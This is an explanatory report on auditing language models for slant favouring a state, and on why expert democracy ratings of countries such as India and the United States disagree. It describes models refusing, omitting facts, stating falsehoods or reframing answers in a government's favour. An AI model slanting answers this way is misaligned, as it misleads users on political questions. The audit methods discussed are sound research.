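# Measuring national political slant in language models when experts disagree

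## What does it mean for a language model to favour a state?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen all run on such models, and people consult them on political questions, such as who a dissident was, whether a country is democratic, or which side began a war. Models from different countries do not always give the same answers. Researchers therefore run audits, in which they put a fixed list of questions to several models and compare the answers to see whether they favour the developer's own state.

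State-aligned slant is a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favour the positions or image of a particular state. The tendency has to be systematic because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so one answer proves little. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. The definition leaves out intention, which an outsider can seldom establish, as Noels, Bied and colleagues concede about their own audit in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025).

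A model can also favour a state other than its developer's. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that American commercial models gave answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. So it helps to have a separate term, model origin, for the home country of the organisation that developed a model. Model origin can itself be unclear, because companies build products on other companies' models. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

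Framing is the way an answer uses wording, emphasis and omission to present a subject, even when every statement in it is true. The idea comes from the study of news. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) compare three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened by reporting that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times reported that Iraqis disputed the death toll and that anger would rise. Al Jazeera's English site reported that the only corpses at the hospital were civilians. These reports could all be true and still give readers different impressions of the battle.

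Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that later work uses. To frame is to select some aspects of a matter and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular reading of the problem, its causes, its morality or its remedy. He describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 72 per cent of subjects chose a disease programme when told it would save 200 of 600 people. Only 22 per cent chose the same programme when told that 400 would die.

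### Four forms of slant

The Chinese government imprisoned Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate, after he called for political reform and an end to one-party rule. A language model's answer to a question about him can favour the Chinese state by refusing to discuss him, leaving out facts that reflect badly on the state, stating something false, or arranging true facts to make him look bad.

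Refusal is the easiest form to count. Noels and colleagues sort refusals by their likely mechanism into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word across different questions, and refusals that the model itself composes. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, a 2025 paper, treats censorship as only one kind of refusal, since models also refuse for safety reasons or for lack of information. It can be hard to tell whether a refusal is political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

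A refusal suggests that a model treats two countries differently only if the model answers when the countries' names are swapped. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave models invented conflicts between two countries and then swapped the names. In pairs with real tensions or recent fighting, one Qwen model rejected the premise in only one version 22.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also refused often, but usually in both versions, and its one-sided refusals came to 3.8 per cent.

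An answer that omits important facts can still look complete. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. To count omissions, researchers first have to decide what an answer should include. Noels and colleagues admit that they have no independent list of what a model should mention about a politician, so they use consensus. If a large enough share of the models' answers mention an accusation or an achievement, they count its absence from other answers as an omission. This is workable, but it judges models against each other, so it misses facts that nearly all of them leave out.

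False statements are the crudest form of favouring a state. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's audit described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. But models also make things up when they know little about a subject, and between 6 and 10 per cent of the non-Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate. A model's error rate is therefore weak evidence of favouritism unless it is compared with the rates of other models.

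Favourable framing is harder to identify. An answer that opens with Liu's conviction for inciting subversion and mentions his Nobel Prize only in its last line may contain no errors. Abboud and colleagues give the example of the same military conduct being called a "security operation" when one country carries it out and an "invasion" when another does. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) warns that bias can appear through emphasis and selective evidence even when the individual facts are correct.

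These forms overlap. Entman counted omission as part of framing, and in a loose sense it is, but auditors score it separately when they can name the missing fact. Calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational training center" is a euphemism, but it is also arguably false. One answer can also combine several forms. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as one, added that China is a country ruled by law, and offered to help with something else.

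It is still useful to count the forms separately, because one can fall while another rises. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 21,708 answers from models that accept images as well as text. They scored the answers with judge models, which are language models that score or compare the answers of other models. Across four generations of Qwen, explicit refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 per cent of answers, while framing that advanced the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8 to 33.0 per cent. An audit that counted only refusals would have reported an improvement. The generations differ in size and design, so the cause of these changes is uncertain.

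The subtler forms are also harder to score. In the same study, three human experts labelled a sample of 200 answers. Their agreement was 0.97 on refusal, 0.62 on whether the facts were complete and correct, and 0.39 on framing. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

### Three kinds of question

What counts as a wrong answer depends on the question. "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" is a settled question because informed people do not dispute the facts that answer it, so it is factually wrong to say he was a Japanese scientist. The question remains settled even if a government denies those facts. Otherwise, any state could remove a question from an audit by objecting to it.

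Accuracy scoring works for settled questions. Pan and Xu listed the key components of a correct answer and called a response completely inaccurate if it failed to convey them. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest. Their method matched human judgements of accuracy 83 per cent of the time. But an accuracy score misses some of the slant in an answer, since one that mentions Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Prize only in its last line would still pass.

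"Is India a democracy?" is a contested question, meaning that competent experts disagree on it because of concepts, evidence or judgement. Some expert projects class India as a democracy and others as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democratic standards. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) addressed the conceptual side of such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, observing that people who argue over the use of a concept usually assume some agreement about its proper use. Two people can argue over whether a picture is "painted in oils" or in tempera because they share an idea of what oil paint is. Nobody can assume such agreement for some concepts. According to Marossi (2021), in *Conceptual Disputes in Political Theory*, Gallie had in mind a few concepts, such as democracy and justice, where disagreement about meaning is also disagreement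 about wider values.

Any answer key for the India question takes a side, so scoring a model's "yes" or "no" against one measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. An answer can still be wrong in other ways, such as misreporting an election result or stating that experts agree when they do not. A model's answers can also rest on a lenient definition of democracy for India and a strict one for Pakistan. Of these faults, this inconsistency reveals the most about slant, and an auditor can detect it only by comparing answers about several countries.

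"Should public order come before free speech?" is a normative question. It asks what people ought to value, so two people who agree on every fact can answer it differently. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat whether climate change is occurring as a factual question, but not whether to favour a carbon tax. For questions of the second kind, they propose testing whether an answer is acceptable rather than correct. They define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from the opposing sides while keeping their approval equal.

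They tested this on 20 American issues with 7,434 participants. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did well, with an average difference in approval between the sides below 5 per cent. The standard is attractive, but it needs an agreed list of sides. A survey can supply that list within one country. But in a dispute between states, somebody must decide whose citizens to ask, and American and Chinese panels could pick different answers as the neutral one.

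*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every political topic forces some kind of position, since even silence counts as one, and that developers can therefore only approximate neutrality. On that view, an answer to a normative question cannot reach an incorrect conclusion, but it can still misstate who holds which opinion or present a value judgement as a fact.

### How slant enters a model

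Developers build a model in stages, and slant can enter at each of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the open web and some of it written by states. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found such passages in 1.64 per cent of the documents, which is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

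They then tested whether such text changes answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an American model, on articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the wider pattern also appears in a newer model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports an audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, which found that the less free a country's media, the more the model's answers in that country's language favoured those in power.

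Next, in post-training, the developer uses example replies and ratings to teach the model to hold a conversation and to prefer some answers over others. If the developer rewards evasive replies about a dissident, the model will learn to give them. Laws can also affect this stage. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values".

The finished service may add filters, which are separate software that blocks some questions or answers. Pan and Xu found that certain questions to Ernie Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, produced a suggestion to change the subject, and the conversation then disappeared from the user's history. Whoever deploys the model can also place standing instructions before the user's question, usually where the user can't see them. Filters and instructions can both be changed without retraining the model. Waight and colleagues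 note that xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software for its chatbot, Grok, had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

An auditor's access to a model determines which of these routes the audit can detect. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numerical parameters produced by training, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Researchers who do so avoid the public service's filters and instructions, and see only the effects of pretraining and post-training. Researchers who query the service see the combined effects of training, filters and instructions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, supported languages and moderation policies all at once, and that outsiders have trouble separating these influences.

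### Why a gap is not yet a slant

An auditor scores an answer by comparing it with a reference standard, which may be a rating, a text or another set of answers. In an invented example, an expert project gives India 4 out of 10 for democracy and an Indian model gives it 6. The model's rating may be too generous, or the experts' too harsh. Or both ratings may be fair but use different definitions of democracy, with the experts giving more weight to press freedom and the model's answer resting on competitive elections. All three explanations fit the same two-point gap, so asking the question a thousand more times would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

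Waight and colleagues could explain the gap between their models' answers because they had produced it. They asked versions of Llama 2 whether China is an autocracy. The original and a version trained on 64,000 extra documents of ordinary Chinese web text both answered that it is. A version trained on 64,000 extra state-scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The two retrained versions differed by design only in the added text, so the text is the likely cause. An auditor of a finished commercial model has no comparable version to test against. If that model gave the same answer about people's democracy, it might reflect slant, or it might apply a concept of democracy that Chinese officials use and most Western political scientists reject. Whether adopting the official concept is itself slant, as some would say, depends on whose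 concept should be the default.

Gentzkow and colleagues met the same problem with newspapers. If an outlet misreports a fact, we can compare its report with a truthful one and say how biased it is. But if it chooses among many true facts, we can usually say only that it leans further to one side than another outlet does. A selection from the middle does not solve this, because in their analysis it has "no special normative status". Likewise, a midpoint between a Chinese and an American model is just a third position. The experts' 4 out of 10 may deserve more weight than that midpoint, but how much depends on how they arrived at it.

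## Why do expert ratings of the same country disagree?

A rating project makes five decisions to produce a figure like that 4 out of 10. It chooses a concept of democracy, picks indicators of it, finds people to score them, combines the scores into one number, and sets cut-offs that turn the number into a label. Two projects can differ at any of these steps, and the label alone doesn't show where.

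The largest project is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Regimes of the World applies its own rules to V-Dem's data to classify countries into regime types such as liberal democracy and closed autocracy. Freedom House is an American advocacy organisation, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) belongs to the company that publishes The Economist. The American Center for Systemic Peace produces Polity. Two academic datasets, the Lexical Index and Boix-Miller-Rosato (named after its three authors), cover narrower questions. Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) compares all of these except Boix-Miller-Rosato.

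| Project | Concept | Who scores | How scores combine | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Five versions: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative, egalitarian | Usually five or more outside experts per question | Weighted sums and products | None; a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Regimes of the World | Electoral and liberal democracy | V-Dem's experts | A series of tests, all of which a country must pass | Four types; a democracy needs an electoral score above 0.5 |
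| Freedom House | Political rights and civil liberties | In-house and outside analysts | Sum of 25 indicators | Free, Partly Free, Not Free; a separate test for "electoral democracy" |
| EIU | Elections, civil liberties, government, participation, political culture | One or two experts per country, plus opinion surveys | Mostly averages | 8, 6 and 4 on a scale of 10 |
| Polity | Competition for office and limits on the executive | Its own researchers | Weighted sum from −10 to +10 | Democracy from +6 |
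| Lexical Index | Competitive elections, then who may vote, then liberties | Mainly one researcher | A ladder; each rung requires those below it | The rungs themselves |
| Boix-Miller-Rosato | Contested elections, with a vote for most men | Its authors | All conditions must hold | Yes or no |

### From a concept to a label

All of these projects require competitive elections, but they differ over what else they count. The EIU includes political participation and political culture, so a country with clean elections but apathetic citizens loses points there that it would keep at Polity. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) aims to measure the freedoms people enjoy in practice rather than the performance of governments, so an insurgent group can lower a country's score.

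Choosing indicators involves decisions about place and time that are easy to miss. Freedom House rates Indian Kashmir separately, so its score for India leaves out conditions there. V-Dem's experts assess the conduct of elections only in election years, and those scores carry over to the years between elections.

Scoring a country requires judgement. The Lexical Index minimizes this by relying mostly on things that are easy to observe, such as whether several parties compete. V-Dem asks experts about things that are hard to observe, such as censorship, and reconciles their answers with a statistical model. At Freedom House and the EIU, analysts settle their differences by discussion. According to Our World in Data, V-Dem also publishes each anonymous expert's scores, so outsiders can see how much the experts disagreed.

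How an index combines its components can change whether a country counts as a democracy. V-Dem's electoral index has five components: suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five, and the other half is their product. If a country scores 0.7 on every component, the average is 0.7 but the product is only 0.17, so the index is 0.43. That is below the 0.5 that Regimes of the World requires of a democracy, while a plain average would be well above it. V-Dem multiplies the components because they depend on each other, so that a fair vote count, for example, is worth less if the opposition could not campaign.

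The liberal index repeats the idea. It combines the electoral index, E, with an index L that covers checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties:

liberal index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

For 2025, India has an E of 0.38 and an L of 0.58, which combine to give 0.26. A simple average of the two would give 0.48 without any change in the experts' opinions of India.

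The last step is to sort countries into categories using cut-off scores. The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* lists the EIU's cut-offs: full democracies score above 8, flawed democracies between 6 and 8, hybrid regimes between 4 and 6, and authoritarian regimes below 4. These are round numbers that don't correspond to any particular political change.

### India and the United States

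*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), classes India as an electoral autocracy. It classes the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one for the first time in over 50 years. Other projects classify the two countries differently. The EIU figure for India is from Punjab Outlook's *Comparing Indian democracy with America*.

| Measure | India | United States |
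|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral index, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| V-Dem liberal index, 2025 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Regimes of the World, 2025 | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal |
| Freedom House, 2025 | 62 of 100, Partly Free | 81 of 100, Free |
| EIU, 2025 | 6.96, flawed democracy | 7.65, flawed democracy |
| Polity | +9 (2018), democracy | +5 (2020), not a democracy |

Freedom House has a second label, "electoral democracy", that is closer to what V-Dem measures. *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026) sets minimums of 7 points for the electoral process, 20 for political rights as a whole and 30 for civil liberties. India meets all three with scores of 11, 31 and 31, though it passes the civil liberties minimum by only one point. It is therefore an electoral democracy under Freedom House's rule but an autocracy under the Regimes of the World rule.

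The two projects report many of the same faults. Freedom House gives India 2 points out of 4 for free and independent media and describes harassment of journalists. V-Dem's report, quoted by The Wire (2026), an Indian news site, also blames deteriorating freedom of expression and attacks on civil society and the opposition. But Freedom House adds its points, so India's full marks for free and fair national elections offset its poor marks for the press. With V-Dem's multiplication, a weak press reduces the value of the elections. So a good part of this dispute comes from how the projects combine scores and where they set the cut-off. Some of it may also come from the scoring, since V-Dem's experts could rate the elections themselves lower.

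The EIU classes both India and the United States as flawed democracies. That category spans two points, and the EIU's average includes components such as participation that V-Dem's electoral index leaves out. The Lexical Index and Boix-Miller-Rosato, whose series ends in 2020, would rate a country like India more favorably still, because under either scheme a decline in press freedom does not make a country an autocracy as long as its elections stay competitive. India's national elections meet that condition if Freedom House's assessment of them is right.

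Three projects lowered their ratings of the United States in 2025, by very different amounts. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) reports that V-Dem's liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, Freedom House's score from 84 to 81, and the EIU's from 7.85 to 7.65. The declines differ partly because the projects measure different things. V-Dem's liberal index gives heavy weight to checks on the executive, where its experts saw much of the damage. Its electoral index fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. V-Dem notes that this index could fall only so far because the scores for the conduct of elections still described 2024.

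The rest looks like a disagreement about evidence. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) credits American courts with "holding the line" and so limiting the decline to 0.2. According to Pew Research Center, V-Dem's experts rated both judicial and legislative constraints on the president at their lowest in over 100 years. These judgements are hard to reconcile, and a clearer definition of democracy would not settle which is right.

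Polity disagreed earlier and more sharply, cutting the United States from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, when Regimes of the World still counted the country as a liberal democracy. In January 2025, Polity wrote that the United States "lies at the cusp of autocracy". Its score has only a few components, so a changed judgement about one or two of them can move a country several points. Polity also lacks steady funding and no longer publishes annual updates, which makes it a poor reference standard for a current audit.

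### Why indices that agree can still classify differently

A high correlation between these indices is weak evidence that they agree on a country with middling scores, and no evidence that they use the same cutoff. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across all countries, so large differences, such as that between Norway and North Korea, dominate it. The indices agree on those large differences and therefore correlate highly, which researchers often cite to defend them.

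If a rival index copied V-Dem's electoral score for every country but set its cut-off for democracy at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. Yet about a dozen countries, including Hungary, Indonesia and Mexico, would count as democracies only on the rival index. Many countries are near the middle of the scale, with 32 of the 179 in V-Dem's 2025 data scoring between 0.40 and 0.60.

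A country's classification can contradict the ranking it comes from. Canada scores 0.74 on V-Dem's liberal index and Italy 0.64, but Regimes of the World classes Italy as a liberal democracy and Canada as an electoral one. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains that a democracy of either kind needs free and fair multiparty elections and an electoral index above 0.5. A liberal democracy must also have transparent laws, access to justice for both men and women, and broadly liberal institutions overall, and failing any one of these tests disqualifies it. Canada and Italy both score 0.87 for liberal institutions overall, so Canada probably falls short on transparent laws or access to justice.

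Regimes of the World marks borderline cases. V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty around each estimate. When that margin crosses a boundary between categories, the classification adds a plus if the country could belong to the next category up, or a minus if it could belong to the next one down. The United States and Canada are electoral democracies with a plus, while Italy is a liberal democracy with a minus. Nord and colleagues count 13 democracies that could be autocracies and 8 autocracies that could be democracies. Their best estimate is 87 democracies, but the number could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95.

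India has no grey-zone sign because its electoral score of 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, is well below 0.5. It did have a sign for several years. The Wire quotes V-Dem's 2025 report as placing India in the "grey zone" of electoral democracy in 2015, in the grey zone of electoral autocracy in 2017, and among the confirmed electoral autocracies by 2019. V-Dem's classifications can therefore support a model that dates the change to 2017 or one that dates it to 2019.

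The signs account only for measurement error, not for disagreement about the concept, the multiplication or the 0.5. The missing sign therefore does not mean that experts in general agree about India. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the project's main indices but has not officially endorsed Regimes of the World, the source of the label.

### Gallie and the governments' objections

Better data can reduce measurement error, but Gallie thought that some disputes over concepts would persist whatever the data. He defined an essentially contested concept as a term of praise for something complex, whose parts people can reasonably rank differently. What counts as an example can change with circumstances, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the term. He identified several such parts in democracy: the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every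 citizen to reach political office, and the continuous participation of citizens in political life. Someone who ranks participation first is using the word as properly as someone who ranks elections first.

Gallie required people with rival definitions of democracy to trace their uses of the word back to a shared original example, or exemplar, whose authority they all accept. Without one, they are using the same word for different things. His exemplar for democracy was a long tradition of political demands and revolts, in which the French Revolution had a large place. V-Dem handles the problem practically, by publishing a separate index for each of five conceptions of democracy. All five have electoral democracy at their core, so they don't cover every rival definition.

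The Chinese government offers a conception of democracy that the expert ratings leave out. *China: Democracy That Works*, a white paper published by its State Council Information Office in December 2021, calls the country's system "whole-process people's democracy". The term covers elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight, and the paper judges the system by its results as well as its procedures. It argues that voters who wake up only to cast a ballot and then go dormant do not have true democracy. It says that China has no opposition parties and describes a system in which other parties cooperate under the Communist Party. It also holds that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, rather than a handful of outsiders.

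Some of this is a respectable position, and close to Gallie's third strand. The best reply starts from the white paper's own tests, such as whether people can voice their demands without hindrance and whether power is effectively restrained, which are partly questions of fact. Freedom House reports that in September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison, soon after an earlier term. V-Dem also scores public deliberation and participation separately from elections, and China gets 0.23 and 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1, so it does badly even on the parts of democracy that the white paper stresses. And if the people are to be the judges, they need to be able to judge unfavourably without danger. A defender could still say that V-Dem's experts bring liberal assumptions to every question they score, but that claim of shared bias needs its own evidence.

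India's government, by contrast, accepts the usual definition of democracy. It says that India meets it and that the raters are unfit to judge. In 2021 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed them as "self-appointed custodians of the world". Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora argued in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, a 2022 working paper for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, that Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem rely on the opinions of a small number of unknown experts. They also noted that Freedom House gave India the same status as during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government jailed its opponents and censored the press. Part of the Indian press agrees. Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) objects to sorting countries into "neat, watertight, political categories" at all.

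The comparison with the Emergency is weak because it only compares labels. "Partly Free" covers a wide range of scores, and two countries, or one country at two times, can receive it for different reasons. The complaint about anonymous experts is stronger, especially against the EIU, which uses one or two experts per country and publishes scores only for its five broad pillars. However, the EIU also rates India most favorably of the three. The complaint is weaker against V-Dem because critics can download the individual scores and dispute them one by one. Our World in Data adds that V-Dem's experts are often nationals or residents of the country they rate. V-Dem found that country of origin was the only personal trait that consistently predicted scores, with domestic experts giving harsher ones. Given that pattern, recruiting more Indians would not obviously raise India's score. None of this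 shows that the experts are right.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two expert ratings conflict, or a model conflicts with both, an auditor needs to know what kind of disagreement it is. A conceptual dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on every fact. Whether a country with competitive elections but a muzzled press is an autocracy is mostly a conceptual question, so hiring more coders (the people who assign the scores) will not settle it. It is better to include the definition in the question, or to ask about the press and the courts separately, than to mark either answer wrong.

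Experts who share a definition can still lack evidence. Before the 2025 state election in Bihar, India's election commission introduced new identity checks for voters. The opposition says these checks removed legitimate voters from the rolls, and the government denies manipulation. Freedom House reports that the commission was still extending the checks to other states at the end of the year. Until somebody establishes how many eligible people lost their vote, a good answer is that the matter is unresolved. An auditor can fault a model for a confident answer either way, and should date the reference standard because later evidence may change it.

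Random coder error is the least troublesome of the four causes. Coders sometimes misread a question or forget an event, but with enough coders these mistakes roughly cancel. The interval around a rating reflects the error that remains. V-Dem puts the American liberal index for 2025 at 0.57, with a 68 per cent interval from 0.51 to 0.62, so a model's answer of 0.60 does not show slant in favour of the United States. The auditor should score answers against the interval rather than the point estimate, and should not treat a country's label as settled if it carries a plus or minus.

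Bias pushes scores in one direction, so adding coders from the same pool makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If the experts are too hard on India, an auditor who compares models with them will rate a fair model as pro-Indian and a model that memorised their ratings as neutral. Comparing two models' ratings of the same country is safer, because any bias in the expert rating shifts both models' measured slant equally.

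## How do rating projects correct for experts who use a scale differently?

Two experts can agree on what happened in a country and still score it differently. For example, V-Dem asks experts to rate a country's freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means killings happen occasionally, and a 3 means there are a few isolated cases. Two experts who know of the same six deaths could reasonably choose different scores. Survey researchers call this differential item functioning. Because of it, a plain average of the scores depends partly on which experts a project recruited.

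V-Dem uses a statistical measurement model to estimate a country's true level from several coders' scores while allowing for differences between the coders. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which adapts item response theory. Testing specialists use this theory to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions.

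### From impression to score

Every country has a true level, z, on a continuous scale in a given year. Nobody observes z directly. Each coder forms an impression of it, which equals z plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, whose width σ is larger for careless or poorly informed coders. The coder then turns the impression into a score by comparing it with personal thresholds, the points at which that coder moves from one score to the next. A scale from 0 to 3 has three thresholds.

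These assumptions give the probability that a coder reports the score k:

Pr(score = k) = Φ(γ_k − βz) − Φ(γ_(k−1) − βz)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The symbols γ_k and γ_(k−1) are the coder's thresholds at the top and bottom of score k, each divided by σ to express it in units of that coder's typical error. The symbol β is 1/σ and measures how closely the coder's scores follow the true level. The first term is the chance that the coder's impression falls below the top of the band for score k. Subtracting the chance that it falls below the bottom leaves the chance that it lands inside the band. The lowest score has no bottom threshold, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no top threshold, so its first term is 1.

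Suppose a country has z = 0.5 and two coders rate it, both with β = 1. Coder A has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, and coder B has thresholds at −0.5, 0.75 and 1.5. A's chance of answering 2 is Φ(1 − 0.5) − Φ(0 − 0.5) = 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The same method gives the other chances.

| Score | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 16% |
| 1 | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 38% | 24% |
| 3 | 31% | 16% |

A most often answers 2 and B most often answers 1, although they see the same country equally well. If they each scored it from scratch many times, A would average 1.93 and B 1.40. That gap of about half a point comes entirely from their different thresholds.

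A low β, by contrast, scatters an expert's scores towards both ends of the scale. If A's errors were twice as large and the thresholds stayed in the same places, β would be 0.5 and the γs would shrink to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A would then answer 3 in 40 per cent of cases and 0 in 23 per cent. With β near zero, the scores would be noise. V-Dem estimates every z, β and γ together and gives more weight to coders with a higher β.

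The project has no independent record of which coders are right, so it has to infer β largely from how well a coder's scores track those of others who rated the same cases. This works if coders make their mistakes independently, but if most share a mistake, a coder who avoids it will look unreliable.

The correction seems to be worth the trouble. In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (2018), Marquardt and Pemstein tested such models on V-Dem data and on simulated experts. The models beat simple averages when experts differed in reliability and in their use of the scale, and they generally performed well even when the simulated experts did not differ. In later simulations, reported in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (2023), simple averages did about as well under some conditions. Marquardt and Pemstein both helped build V-Dem's model, and simulations can include only the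 kinds of error that their designers thought of.

### Putting different countries on one scale

The experts on a single country typically rate the same decades, so it's easy to see who is stricter. Comparing experts on different countries is much harder because most experts rate only one country. Suppose five experts give country X a 2 and five others give country Y a 2. The two countries may be equally free, or Y's experts may be more lenient, and you can't tell which from those ten scores alone.

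An expert who rates both countries can help show whether the two groups of experts use the scale differently. Say one of X's experts gives X a 2, as the other four do, and also rates Y, giving it a 1. This expert is stricter than Y's own experts, who gave Y a 2. Since the expert agrees with the other four about X, this suggests that X's experts are all strict. The estimate for Y should therefore be lower than the one for X, even though both countries got all 2s from their own experts.

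V-Dem's bridge coders are experts who rate a second country over a long period. There are 600 to 700 of them, and they rate an average of 2.5 countries each. Another 350 or so experts have rated several extra countries for a single date, usually in 2012. This is thin coverage for thousands of experts and about 180 countries, and in V-Dem's own tests, even this much bridging did not fully solve the problem of comparing countries.

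Pemstein and colleagues assume that each coder's thresholds lie near the average for experts on the same country, and that each country's average lies near a world average. Ratings from a single bridge coder therefore also help adjust the estimates for other experts on the same country. They concede that they set the permitted distances from these averages somewhat arbitrarily, after much experimenting.

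Bridging also requires an expert to apply the same thresholds to both countries, but an expert may hold a familiar country to a higher standard than a foreign one. Pemstein and colleagues list this among the problems their model does not yet handle well. The expert must also know the second country well enough to judge it. Some experts who rated extra countries for 2012 saw them so differently from the specialists that their scores created artificial jumps in the time series. V-Dem now uses these extra scores only to estimate thresholds.

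V-Dem found at least one large difference in standards because experts on the period before 1900 and experts on the modern era had both rated the years from about 1900 to 1920. The first group tended to score more generously, probably because most countries were less democratic before 1900 and the experts adjusted their expectations. Without these shared ratings, the nineteenth century would have looked freer than it was.

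### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a description of an invented case that all coders score. Since everyone reads the same text, differences between their scores reflect their thresholds, apart from random error. If an invented country is at 0.4 and both coders in the example perceive it accurately, A gives it a 2 and B gives it a 1. If they then gave a real country the same pair of scores, that wouldn't show that they disagree about it.

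King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed the method for ordinary surveys. In 2002 they asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely judged free and fair.

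The respondents also rated the say of five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win. Another, Moses, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with the same respondent's ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed. The surveys covered only a few provinces and there was no correct figure to check the results against, but the corrected order fits what is known about the two political systems much better.

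The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the real case. This would fail if respondents required more influence to say that they themselves had "a lot of say" than to say that Alison did. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the invented case in the same way, apart from random error, which would not hold if some respondents thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections.

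V-Dem introduced vignettes in its 2015–16 update, with 116 covering 31 questions, and now has them for essentially all the questions its experts answer. The vignettes name no country or year. V-Dem writes them to fall close to the boundary between two scores, where they are most informative about experts' thresholds, and replaces those that experts rank inconsistently. Answering them is optional, and experts who choose to do so usually see vignettes for about a fifth of their questions.

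For V-Dem, response consistency is the more doubtful assumption. Domestic experts tend to give harsher scores, and their vignette ratings will reveal this only if they are strict about everything. If they are strict only about their own country, their ratings of the invented countries in the vignettes will look normal. An auditor who gives vignettes to language models has to make the same assumption.

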